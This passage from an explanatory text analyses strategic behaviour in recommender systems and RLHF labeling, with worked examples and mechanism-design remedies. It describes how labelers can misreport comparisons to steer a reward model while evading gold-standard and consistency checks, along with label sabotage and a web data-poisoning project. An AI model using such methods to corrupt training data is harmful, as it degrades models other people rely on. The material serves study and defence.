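With these numbers, the campaign works only if between 13 and 71 people take part. The pattern is still too weak with fewer people. With more, almost all the readers of the popular novel seem to like both books, so the data contain mostly one pattern of taste and the platform again discards what distinguishes the nine.

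Fedorova and colleagues give two conditions that guarantee success. Each participant must rate the promoted item below their own favourite, or they might get it themselves. The numbers must also satisfy

c² < min(σ², r²K + S) − r × √n × A.

Here c is the cut-off, σ is the strength of the majority's weakest pattern, r is the false rating and K is the number of participants. S is the sum of the squared honest ratings of the promoted item, n is the number of popular items, and A is the highest total rating that participants give any one of them. The last term is there because participants who all like the same popular item make the patterns harder to tell apart. In the example with fifty participants, the right side is 41 − 40, or 1, while the left side is 16. The campaign works even though this condition fails, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

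#### Who gains from a campaign

The fifty participants gain nothing for themselves, because they would have received the popular novel anyway. Fedorova and colleagues point out that the participants would still take part if they cared even slightly about the nine. But in this model people lose nothing by giving a false rating, so their own-choice weight is effectively zero. If each false rating took some effort, most people would prefer to leave it to others, and a campaign that needed 13 participants might attract only 10.

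The platform has little reason to prevent these campaigns. They make its recommendations more accurate, and if it earns money from engagement, it also benefits from the extra activity. Fedorova and colleagues note the irony that users often see the campaigns as protests against the platform.

The result doesn't carry over to the lunch program, because readers don't all have to read the same book. A platform that learns more about what the nine like can serve them better without serving the hundred any worse. If it had to choose one novel for everybody, the nine could gain only if the hundred lost, and the fifty would be acting against their own interests.

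#### A simulated campaign on Goodreads

Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea with records from Goodreads, a website where people rate and list books. They trained a small language model on data from 85,238 users to recommend young-adult novels published in 2015. They gave the model four books at a time, two of which the user had added to their shelf, and it had to pick two. For comparison, they trained other versions on altered records in which 80% of the readers of popular books also promoted ten little-known authors.

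Before the campaign, the model recommended one of these authors' books in 47 of the 149 cases where the user actually wanted it. After the mildest version of the campaign, in which each participant added one book and one earlier interaction with an author, it did so in 145 of them. For one author, the number of interested readers who received the recommendation rose from 2 of 21 to all 21.

The campaign seemed to do almost no harm to other recommendations. The share of users for whom the model got at least one book right fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points from 98.8%. But this measure is lenient, because picking two of the four books at random would get at least one right 83% of the time, and a user who went from two correct recommendations to one would not count as harmed. An 80% participation rate is also far higher than most real campaigns could reach, though Fedorova and colleagues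 expect smaller ones to work too.

All the participants in this campaign were simulated, so it shows what readers could achieve but not whether they would act this way. In a separate survey of 100 people who used such platforms, 32 said they had interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence what others saw.

### A test with three people and one assistant

None of these experiments has one assistant choose for several people with different payoffs. Fedorova and colleagues know of no large behavioural experiment even on the broader question of how people act to change each other's feeds. The evidence closest to the bandit model therefore comes from people who trained an AI alone, people who shaped their own feeds, and simulated readers.

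A direct test would need only three players and three coloured buttons. The experimenter could give one player Asha's payoffs, scaled to $5, $4 and $1, and tell her that the other two had split between her second and last choices. An assistant would then press the button with the most votes, breaking ties at random. If her own press earned her nothing, switching to her second choice would gain her 67 cents on average. If her own press paid twice as much as the assistant's, switching would lose her $1.33 on average. The model predicts that she will switch in the first case and press her favourite in the second. Because the buttons have no meaning outside the experiment, she would have no views about which one an AI should press.

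The same game could also show whether players care about the group. Asha's switch hurts the group with the first set of payoffs for Bruno and Chloe and helps it with the second, but her own gain is the same in both. A purely self-interested player who could see everyone's payoffs would therefore switch equally often in both cases. If people show the same concern for others here that Treiman and colleagues believe they found in the ultimatum game, they should switch more often when switching helps the group.

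## Labelers who misreport comparisons used to train a model

Chatbot companies already train one model on the choices of many people and then offer it to everyone. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it down into four steps:

1. Labelers rank or compare several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as which one is less harmful.
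2. If several people judged the same outputs, the company combines their judgments, for example by majority.
3. The company uses the results to train a reward model, a program that gives any possible output a score.
4. It then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

In the lunch program's terms, the possible outputs are the arms, a comparison between two of them is a pull, and the trained model's output is the order placed for the whole office. A labeler has less freedom than Ruth, who can pick any of the three places, because the company decides which two outputs to compare. Ruth also eats what she orders, whereas a labeler who marks one answer about mortgages as better than another gets nothing from either answer. Nieman Lab reports that Outlier, a labeling platform owned by the data company Scale AI, pays its workers by the hour, so they earn the same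 whichever output they mark as better. The own-choice weight w is therefore zero. Fickinger and colleagues' remedy of raising w isn't available either, because the labeler gets nothing from the choice that could be made more important.

The definition of honesty used so far also doesn't work when the weight is zero, because a labeler with w = 0 would have no reason to choose one label over another if no model were learning from the labels. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a different definition. Each labeler has true values and labels honestly by following the noisy-choice model with those values. A strategic labeler picks false values and labels as someone with those values would. Labelers care only about what the trained model does.

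Companies can also add penalties. Coyne describes two common checks. Designers compare some labels with "gold-standard" answers they wrote themselves, or they measure how often labelers agree with one another. Both checks can make lying risky, but they also count against sincere labels that are unusual. An honest labeler with rare tastes may start copying the majority to keep the job, which distorts the data even though the labeler has no wish to sway the model. To avoid being caught, a careful liar would answer the obvious cases correctly and lie only about close calls, where honest labelers also disagree.

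### Pretending to dislike what someone else wants

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two labelers and two features. Suppose Maya cares only about how brief a chatbot's answers are, and Leo only about how well it cites sources. The company must choose between style a, which scores 1/2 on both features, and style b, which scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on sources. The system estimates each labeler's values from their labels, adds the estimates and picks the style with the higher total.

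| | Style a | Style b |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's true payoff | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Leo's true payoff | 1/2 | 0 |
| **True welfare** | 1 | 3/4 |
| Maya's payoff as the system infers it from false labels | 0 | 3/4 |
| **Welfare as the system then infers it** | 1/2 | 3/4 |

With honest labels, the system picks style a. Maya's true values for brevity and sources are (1, 0). If she labels as if they were (1, −1), pretending to dislike sources as much as she likes brevity, the system picks style b. Her payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4, Leo's falls from 1/2 to 0, and welfare falls from 1 to 3/4.

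Her lie would be hard to spot. The rationality coefficient β is 1 in this model, so if Maya compared only these two styles, she would honestly choose b about 56% of the time. She has to raise that to just over 62% to make her preference for b seem stronger than Leo's preference for a. Like Ana, she never has to hide her favourite.

Leo can retaliate by pretending to dislike brevity. The inferred totals are then equal, and if the system breaks the tie with a coin toss, Maya gets 0.625 on average and Leo gets 0.25. Maya still does better, and Leo worse, than if both had been honest, as happened to Alice and Bob with the cleaning robot.

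Changing the system's goal doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues also examine MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to maximize the worst-off labeler's payoff. Suppose Leo now values each feature at 1/2. Style a gives both labelers 1/2, while style b gives Maya 3/4 and Leo 3/8, so the system picks a. If Maya pretends to dislike sources, she appears to get nothing from a, and the system switches to b. This time the lie raises total welfare from 1 to 9/8, but it lowers the worst-off labeler's payoff from 1/2 to 3/8.

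### Exaggerating a feature nobody values

In the first example, Maya's lie destroys a quarter of the pair's welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues give another example in which a single liar destroys nearly all of the group's welfare. In a version with eleven labelers, ten care only about accuracy, which each values at 0.1, and the eleventh, Nora, cares only about humour, which she values at 1. Style a scores just under 1 on accuracy and 0 on humour. Style b scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on humour and just under 1 on emoji, which none of the labelers care about.

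Style a is worth about 1 in total, and style b is worth 0.01, all of it to Nora. If she labels honestly, the system picks a and she gets nothing. If she labels as if she valued only emoji, b appears to be worth very slightly more than a. The system then picks b, Nora gains 0.01, and the group loses 99% of its welfare. If style b had even less humour, the loss would be even closer to 100%.

This attack works only because the system lets one person report much stronger preferences than the others. Nora claims to value emoji at 1, ten times as much as each of the others values accuracy. If the system rescaled everyone's values to the same overall strength, the ten others would easily outweigh her. In the bandit model, requiring payoffs to add up to 1 has the same effect.

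Rescaling would not stop Maya, though. Her false values, scaled down to the strength of her true ones, are about (0.71, −0.71). Style a then appears to be worth 0 to her and style b 0.53, which is still more than the 0.5 that Leo gets from style a.

### What strategyproof training gives up

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a training method can't rule out such lies without a large loss in the worst case. If honest labeling is a dominant strategy for each of k labelers, the method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare, no matter how much data it has.

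The proof treats the training problem as an election. Each possible action has its own feature, so labelers can rank the actions in any order. Each labeler values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and every other action at close to 0. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule, and by Gibbard's theorem, such a rule, if it doesn't use chance, must either always follow one labeler or choose between only two actions.

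Suppose the method always picks the favourite action of one person, the dictator. If that action is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite, the method picks an action worth about 1 in total when another is worth nearly k. If the method can only ever pick one of two actions, everyone in some groups ranks both near the bottom, and welfare is then close to zero.

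Kleine Buening and colleagues leave a gap in their argument about methods that use chance. They treat every such method as a lottery over dictators and two-action rules. In their example, all labelers have different favourites but share the same second choice, which a dictator would never pick. Gibbard's theorem also allows other lotteries. A method could draw a labeler at random and then toss a coin between that person's first and second choices. No labeler could gain by lying, and the method would pick the shared second choice half the time.

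A change to the example closes the gap. Suppose each labeler has a thousand favourites that they value almost equally, and shares only one of them with the others. One labeler's ranking doesn't show which favourite is shared, so a method that draws a labeler at random has little chance of finding it. As the number of favourites grows, this chance falls towards zero and welfare falls towards 1/k of the best possible.

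A random ballot draws one of the k labelers at random and gives that labeler their favourite. As long as no payoffs are negative, average welfare is then at least 1/k of the best possible.

#### Why some voting rules seem to do better

The 1/k limit is consistent with the earlier results on voting because it covers the worst case over any number of actions, while the voting guarantees are for a given number of options, M. With three options, for example, picking one at random is strategyproof and achieves at least a third of the best welfare, however many people there are.

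The voting results also assume that each person's payoffs add up to 1. This assumption lets the harmonic rule improve on a random pick when there are many options. But it doesn't explain the whole difference, because all labelers' payoffs in the examples behind the 1/k limit already have almost the same total, so rescaling them to add up to 1 wouldn't change the result.

With a thousand labelers, the harmonic rule's guarantee is better than 1/1,000 when there are fewer than about 23,000 options. A language model can answer almost any prompt in far more ways than that, so the 1/k limit is more relevant for chatbots.

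### Comparisons as Borda votes

In these examples, the system records who gave each label, whereas standard reward models learn from one anonymous pool of comparisons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard training amounts to a voting rule called Borda count, which here ranks outputs by the average share of comparisons each one wins against each of the others.

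The reward model uses the difference between two outputs' scores to predict how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores until each output's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the scores rank the outputs by their actual wins. The theorem assumes that all pairs come up equally often, that there is unlimited data and that the model can give any output any score.

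A Borda count takes little account of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot trained on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. Suppose that information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, is worth 10 to the 20% of students who need it and −1 to the rest. On average it is worth 1.2 per student, but it loses 80% of its comparisons even though every label is honest, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no deterministic method can always rank outputs by average payoff using only such comparisons.

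#### Marking down the main rival

Borda also gives labelers a reason to lie. To help their favourite, they can mark down its closest rival, even in comparisons that don't include the favourite. Suppose five labelers compare three styles of answer. Three of them rank plain first, then warm, then formal. The other two rank warm first, then plain, then formal. These are the average shares of comparisons each style wins:

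| | All labels honest | The two who like warm best mark formal above plain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 60% |
| Warm | 70% | 70% |
| Formal | 0% | 20% |

The two labelers make warm win by misreporting only comparisons that don't include warm. If the company checked only the comparisons that include warm, it would find nothing wrong.

When both sides use this tactic, they can end up with a style that almost nobody wants. Suppose fifty labelers like plain best and warm second, fifty like warm best and plain second, and one ranks formal first, then plain, then warm. If each group of fifty falsely ranks the other's favourite last, formal wins, although 100 of the 101 labelers like it least.

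An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that people can also influence the result through the comparisons they supply, since adding near-copies of an option can change the Borda winner. They list resistance to strategic labelers among the field's open problems. They also relay Dai and Fleisig's caution about applying voting theorems to language models. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model has a vast range of possible outputs and changes while people are still labeling.

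### Whether labelers try to sway the model

These results show what labelers could gain by lying if they cared about the trained model's behaviour, but many may not. At w = 0, a contractor who never uses the model neither loses nor gains by lying. Someone who contributes one label in ten thousand has little influence even if they do care. For such people, pay and effort probably matter more than the incentives analysed here.

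How labelers can go wrong also depends on their job. Coyne distinguishes labelers who apply the designers' standards to new cases, labelers who provide evidence about facts or public opinion, and labelers who have some authority to decide on the public's behalf, as a kind of "mini-legislature". Strategic voting is an obvious risk in that last role. But labelers who are supposed to apply the designers' standards make a mistake if they follow their own tastes, even sincerely.

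#### Sabotage and saved effort

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor for several AI companies who admitted to sometimes choosing the worst output to sabotage the training, and at other times choosing at random without paying attention. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too.

Like Maya, the saboteur distorts comparisons deliberately, but the aim is to make the model worse rather than to get a preferred style of answer. The account comes from one anonymous person, who was careless as well as hostile.

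Contractors committed most of the misconduct Cox describes to save effort. Labeling companies fired contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work, and one contractor said, "I just needed a little boost". Labels produced this way may shift the model towards another AI's preferences, but the contractors aren't trying to do that.

Some people do distort training data out of conviction. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners faulty code to hide in their pages for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. A source quoted in the article says the project's members work for major US AI companies. But they target scraped web pages instead of labels, and like Cox's contractor, they want to damage AI models.

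Neither Cox nor Landymore describes labelers who misreported their comparisons to get a model they would like better. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few companies would notice a labeler choosing one style 62% of the time instead of 56%.

#### Unstable opinions

There is much more evidence of labelers contradicting themselves. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed two public datasets in which the same people had rated identical or similar items on a 100-point scale. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 20% of the pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the same request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harmfulness rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

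Somebody trying to sway the model would have no reason to rate the same greeting 10 and then 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person had given identical items different ratings. They judged that in 25 of these cases, the content gave people nothing to have a real preference about. In another 14, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, depending on what they noticed. One person, for instance, gave ratings of 87 and 54 to the same neutral chatbot answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

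Carelessness explains some of this, but probably not all. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and the subject.

Inconsistent labelers can nevertheless look to a company like an organised group pushing for a more permissive chatbot. In the dataset on harm, the less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Part of this difference could arise because people who rate nearly everything as very harmful have little room to contradict themselves. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent people, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts.

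Consistency checks therefore help catch careless labelers but not strategic ones. Maya's false labels are as consistent as an honest person's, because she always labels as someone with the values (1, −1) would. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a reward model that gives each output a range of scores instead of a single score, with a wider range where labels conflict. The ranges would show that Maya and Leo disagree on a subject, but not whether either of them was exaggerating.

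#### How much false labels matter

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether labelers notice when their choices are swapped. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained each choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. People didn't report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised the answer they had rejected. Labelers who don't notice such a swap are unlikely to be carefully planning their misreports to sway the model. But these participants had no obvious stake in the outcome, and people might pay closer attention when they care about the subject.

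Wu also flipped labels at random to see how many false ones a reward model could tolerate. The average gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers halved at about 16% false labels in a small model and 33% in a larger one. A lone saboteur among thousands of labelers therefore has little effect, as Cox's contractor suspected. But with 10% of labels flipped, the model's accuracy on the standard test fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a company that relied on this test could miss an organised group of a tenth of its labelers.

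The damage also depends on which labels are false. Flipping the 30% of labels with the clearest preferences did little harm to the reward model, while flipping the 30% with the closest calls erased nearly all of what it had learned. Lies about close calls are the least likely to be caught by a gold-standard check, so a strategic labeler's lies could do more harm than the same number of random mistakes.

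Users who rate a chatbot they rely on have a larger stake than contractors do. For instance, customers of the college-admissions chatbot are training the program that will advise them. Cen and colleagues found that listeners gave different feedback once they believed a music player was learning from it, so chatbot users may well do the same.

Companies may rely less on human comparisons as they use more automatically checkable tasks and synthetic data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this possibility, but say that human preferences are still central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. Especially in safety training, labelers may have strong views about what a chatbot should say to other people, which would give them a reason to distort their labels even if they never use the chatbot.

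## Median, payment and weighting rules for strategic labelers

Maya gained by pretending to dislike sources because the system added up the labelers' values. A company could instead take the median of those values, charge labelers for the effect of their labels, give accurate labelers more influence, or copy one labeler at random. No strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best welfare in general, so each of these remedies either risks a large loss in the worst case or changes an assumption behind that limit.

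### Taking the median

Suppose three labelers value brevity at −0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, where a negative value means the labeler prefers longer answers. The average is about 0.27 and the median, or middle value, is 0.1. Both are positive, so the system should make answers brief.

The labeler at −0.2 can reverse this if the system uses the average. By labeling as if brevity were worth −2, this person lowers the average to about −0.33, and the system makes answers long. The median stays at 0.1, even if the labeler claims −2,000. The labeler could move the median only by reporting a value above 0.1, which would raise it, the wrong direction for someone who likes long answers.

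Kleine Buening and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It has four steps:

1. For each labeler, find the values that best explain that person's labels.
2. Form a confidence set around this estimate, containing all the values that remain plausible given the labels. The set shrinks as the person labels more.
3. Take one set of values from each labeler's confidence set and find the median for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible combination gives a range of medians.
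4. Work out how well each policy, or way of answering, does under the least favourable of these medians. Choose the policy that does best on this test.

The last step steers the system away from policies that look good only because few labels bear on them.

The method assumes the model can set each feature independently, anywhere between a lower and an upper limit. The best policy then sets each feature to its upper limit if the median is positive and to its lower limit if the median is negative. Since only the sign matters, an odd number of labelers with perfectly known values would in effect decide each feature by majority vote.

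#### How much honesty the method guarantees

When the number of labels is limited, labelers still have a small reason to exaggerate. At β = 1, someone who values brevity at 0.1 picks a fully brief answer over a long one only 52.5% of the time. In a hundred such comparisons, the chance that most of this person's honest labels favour the long answer is more than one in four. Labeling as if brevity were worth 1 would make that mistake very unlikely. This exaggeration is harmless because it only helps the system get the sign of the person's preference right.

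Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a labeler's gain from lying is at most of order √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels from each person. Quadrupling the number of labels therefore halves the bound. The bound also depends on how well the labeler's comparisons cover every policy the system might choose, since a lie could lead the system to choose any of them.

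With k labelers, they put the loss of average welfare per labeler at no more than the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The √(d/k) part comes from using the median instead of the average, and the rest comes from errors in estimating people's values. Ignoring constants, the two parts are equal when n = k³, which for a hundred labelers means a million labels each. This is only an upper limit, so in practice far fewer labels may be enough.

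However, the √(d/k) part is too optimistic. It relies on the median approaching the average as more labelers join, which is true for symmetric preferences but not for skewed ones. In the college-admissions example, information about the Pell Grant has a positive average value, but its median value is −1 no matter how many students take part. The method would therefore leave the information out, as the Borda count did.

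#### When features depend on each other

A chatbot can't always change one feature without affecting another, since a very brief answer has little room for sources. Suppose the company can choose only between the two styles from Maya and Leo's example. Style a scores 1/2 on both brevity and sources, while style b scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on sources. Maya now cares a little about sources, and a third labeler, Omar, joins them:

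| | Value of brevity | Value of sources | Payoff from a | Payoff from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Leo | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Omar | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| **True welfare** | | | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Median, all honest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Median, if Maya hides her liking for sources | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

If everyone labels honestly, the system picks style a. If Maya labels as if sources were worth nothing to her, the median value of sources falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the system switches to style b. She gains 0.05 and the group loses 0.35.

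Maya likes sources, but here she can get more brevity only by giving them up. If the model could set the two features independently, both medians would be positive whether or not she lied, and the system would provide as much brevity and as many sources as possible. The proof of the 1/k limit uses options that compete with each other, as brevity and sources do here, so the median method can avoid the limit only when features are independent.

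### Charging for the effect on others

Payments can keep labelers honest without restricting the features. The system still picks the style with the highest total payoff, but it charges each labeler for the loss they cause the others:

charge = (others' total if this labeler had not taken part) − (others' total with this labeler).

The system calculates both totals from the others' labels. Economists call this a VCG payment, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves.

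If Maya, Leo and Omar are honest, the system picks style a. It would pick a without Maya too, so she pays nothing. If she lies to get style b, Leo and Omar receive 0.45 between them instead of 0.85. She then pays the 0.40 difference for a gain of 0.05.

Leo has to pay even though he is honest. Without him, the system would have picked style b, which is worth 1.20 to Maya and Omar together, compared with 1.05 for style a. He pays the difference, 0.15. He still gains, because style a is worth 0.50 to him and style b is worth nothing.

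In general, a labeler's payoff after the charge equals the group's total minus an amount the labeler can't influence. Labelers therefore want the system to maximise the true total, and honesty helps it do so.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm or the hospitals of a city. Each group reports its size and how much it values each possible output. Training maximises the total value to all the groups, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. When calculating each group's charge, the company has to include this penalty in the other groups' total.

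Without charges, a group can nearly always gain by lying. If it sees some value in every output but prefers some to others, it can understate the value of its least favourite, and training then makes that output rarer. With the charges, reporting its size and preferences truthfully is a dominant strategy for each group, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it.

The company has little choice about the charges. Sun and colleagues proved that, for common training methods, any other charges that make honest reporting a dominant strategy can differ from these only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Even if the system misjudges the value of each output by up to ε, a group can gain at most 2ε per member by misreporting its preferences.

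The researchers tested the charges with Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. One simulated group wanted harmless answers and another wanted humour. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or by claiming to dislike what the other group wanted, but its charge then rose by more than it gained. To save computing power, they chose from a limited set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

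#### What payments cost

An ideal payment rule selects the model that maximizes welfare, but it requires a lot of computation. To calculate a group's charge, the company must find the model it would have trained without that group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the final model with versions saved during training, which removes the extra runs but weakens the guarantee that groups will report honestly. The company could also stop the extra runs early. Honesty would remain a dominant strategy, but some charges might become negative, meaning that the company would pay the group.

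Charges make sense for hospitals that already share the bill for a model, but less sense for volunteers. Leo would have to pay 0.15 for giving honest feedback, and many users would rather give none. Companies normally pay contractors for labels, but they could deduct the charge from a flat fee. The fee wouldn't affect honesty as long as it didn't depend on the labels.

The company must also express everyone's payoffs in money, which gives wealthier people more say, much as in the voting systems that Fickinger and colleagues criticised. The charges work only when the company wants to maximise a sum of payoffs, so they don't carry over to MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to help the worst-off labeler.

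### Giving accurate labelers more influence

A company that collects labels week after week can reward honesty with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, proposed a rule of this kind. Each labeler reports the probability that one answer will turn out to be better than another. The system averages the reports, giving more weight to labelers with more influence, and trains the model on the result. Later it learns which answer was better, and updates each person's influence:

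new influence = old influence × (1 − step size × average squared error).

Everyone's influence shrinks, but that of accurate labelers shrinks more slowly, so their share grows.

Because influence falls with squared error, labelers can expect to keep the most influence by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes that an answer has a 70% chance of being better. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. With a step size of 0.1, influence falls by an average of 2.1% per round for the honest report and 3% for the exaggerated one. After a hundred rounds, the honest labeler can expect about two and a half times as much influence as the exaggerator.

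Small changes to the weighting formula can make it worthwhile for labelers to misreport. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) shows that Hedge, a popular method that shrinks a labeler's influence exponentially with their error, rewards some exaggeration. Methods that judge labelers by how well they match the consensus give them a reason to copy the majority.

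They also proved that the system soon does nearly as well as if it had relied on the most accurate labeler from the start. With N labelers and T rounds, its total squared error exceeds that labeler's by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For five labelers, this bound averages 0.12 per round after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000. In a simulation with five labelers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the influence after 500 rounds. In a version that consulted only one labeler per round, the most accurate one had nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds.

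#### What counts as accurate

The 2026 paper applies the rule to questions of fact. A navigation company might ask drivers whether a road was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 p.m., then check their answers against road sensors. Even if the check is wrong with probability ε, a labeler's best report differs from their true belief by at most ε.

No sensor, however, can show whether Maya or Leo is right about brevity. In the 2024 paper, Hao and Duan check labels against what customers turn out to prefer, and assume that labelers expect customers to share their own preferences. But suppose Leo likes style a but knows that 70% of customers prefer style b. To keep his influence, he should report a 70% chance that style b is better, whatever his own preference.

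The rule therefore collects forecasts of other people's tastes. A company may want these, and they suit labelers whose job, in Coyne's account, is to provide evidence about public opinion. But the forecasts don't measure how strongly people feel, and labelers with unusual tastes must predict the majority or lose influence. If the company wanted to measure labelers' own tastes instead, a labeler with 90% of the influence would be close to a dictator.

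The rule also assumes that labelers want influence for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people trying to sway a model care about what the model does. Such a person could build up 90% of the influence by reporting honestly for 499 rounds, then lie in the last round, when they have no future influence to lose. With equal weights among five labelers, that person would have had only 20% of the influence.

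This difference in aims explains the 2024 paper's puzzling claim that the median isn't truthful. Its labelers want the system to pick their own report as the median, whatever that report is. A labeler who cared about the result would have no reason to misreport.

### Copying a labeler at random

The random ballot described earlier also works for training. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study models that repeatedly choose between two options. They describe each model by its impact, meaning how much more of each feature people get from its choices than from coin tosses. A person's payoff is the sum, over all features, of the model's impact on each feature times the value the person places on that feature.

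They proved that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite impact from a menu that only other people's reports can change. The proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem uses the same idea of menus. Listing every rule that fits this description is a long-standing open problem, but they identify a useful family.

In this family, labelers vote on each question separately, and only the direction of their preference counts. Extra votes for an answer must never make it less likely, and an answer with unanimous support must win. Nobody can gain by voting for the answer they like less, because a vote on one question has no effect on the others. The family includes majority vote on each question and random dictatorship, which copies a labeler drawn at random.

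Maya and Omar prefer style b, and Leo prefers style a. A majority vote therefore picks b, for a welfare of 1.20. Copying a random labeler picks b two thirds of the time, for an average welfare of 1.32. Both rules produce less welfare than the 1.55 from style a, but neither gives anyone a reason to lie.

The company can train a single model instead of training a separate one for each labeler and choosing one by lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that a single model can give every person the same average payoff as the lottery, or one as close to it as the company likes.

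#### The loss from ignoring strong preferences

Letting a random labeler decide can lead to a very poor choice. Suppose one of ten labelers would gain 10 if the model gave answer x instead of y, and the other nine would each lose 1. Answer x is better for the group by 1, but a random labeler picks it only 10% of the time, so a coin toss would do better. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, however the lottery is weighted, there are preferences for which it achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. The earlier guarantee of 1/k doesn't apply because they measure payoffs against a coin toss, which allows negative payoffs.

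The loss is smaller when people want similar things. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved an upper limit on it that shrinks as labelers' values move closer to the group's average. They also estimated preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In these datasets, the random rule lost only a limited part of the possible welfare, and lost less where majorities were larger. Some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers still did worse under this rule than they would have with coin tosses, as some did under ordinary RLHF and under the model with the highest total welfare.

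#### Ordinary RLHF as a random labeler

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF already works much like this rule. If a model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, training it on pooled labels has the same average impact as answering each question with a random labeler's label. This result applies to a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities it has learned, so it doesn't contradict the Borda example, where the system always picks the style with the highest score.

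This version of RLHF is strategyproof if labelers never make mistakes, but if they follow the noisy-choice model, they gain by labeling as if their preferences were stronger. At β = 1, Maya's honest labels favor style b only about 51% of the time, so they almost cancel out. If she always marks b as better, her labels count in full. However much she exaggerates, exaggerating more would help her slightly. When all labelers do this, the result approaches the random-labeler rule, under which further exaggeration doesn't help.

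### Using the remedies on actions

These are the main differences between the four remedies, including whether they could work for an assistant that learns from what people do:

| Remedy | What keeps people honest | Main loss | Use with actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Extreme reports can't move the middle one | Ignores how strongly people feel | For a single quantity |
| Payments | People pay for the harm they do to others | Charges and extra training runs | If slips reveal payoffs |
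| Influence for accuracy | Inaccurate reports lose influence | Can't settle conflicts of values | For facts that can be checked |
| Random labeler | One person's choice decides | Misses compromises and strong minority preferences | Yes |

The median could set the share of time that a cleaning robot spends in the kitchen, provided each person's hour of steering shows the share they want. It is less suitable for paths across a coloured floor, because the features aren't independent: a robot with forty steps can visit more blue squares only by visiting fewer of the others. The lunch program has the same problem, because ordering curry means not ordering noodles.

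Payments could work for Ana and Ben if they sometimes make mistakes when they order and the program knows β. Without Ana, the program would order salad, worth 0.6 to Ben. If both are honest, it orders curry, worth 0.4 to each of them, so Ana pays 0.2 a day for Ben's loss and keeps 0.2. If she hides her liking for curry and gets noodles, Ben receives nothing, so she pays 0.6, which is all that noodles are worth to her. But if Ana and Ben never make mistakes, the program can't infer from their orders the payoffs it needs to calculate the charges.

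Giving more influence to people who have been accurate would suit a program that learns from drivers' routes and can check later which roads were clear. It wouldn't work for lunch orders, which are matters of taste and can't be scored for accuracy.

Copying a random person needs the least information, since it requires only that person's favourite. A robot could follow one randomly chosen person's path, and Alice would then have no reason to exaggerate, even if she didn't care about her own hour of steering. The lunch program could copy a random person's order in the same way, though Ana and Ben would still never get curry.
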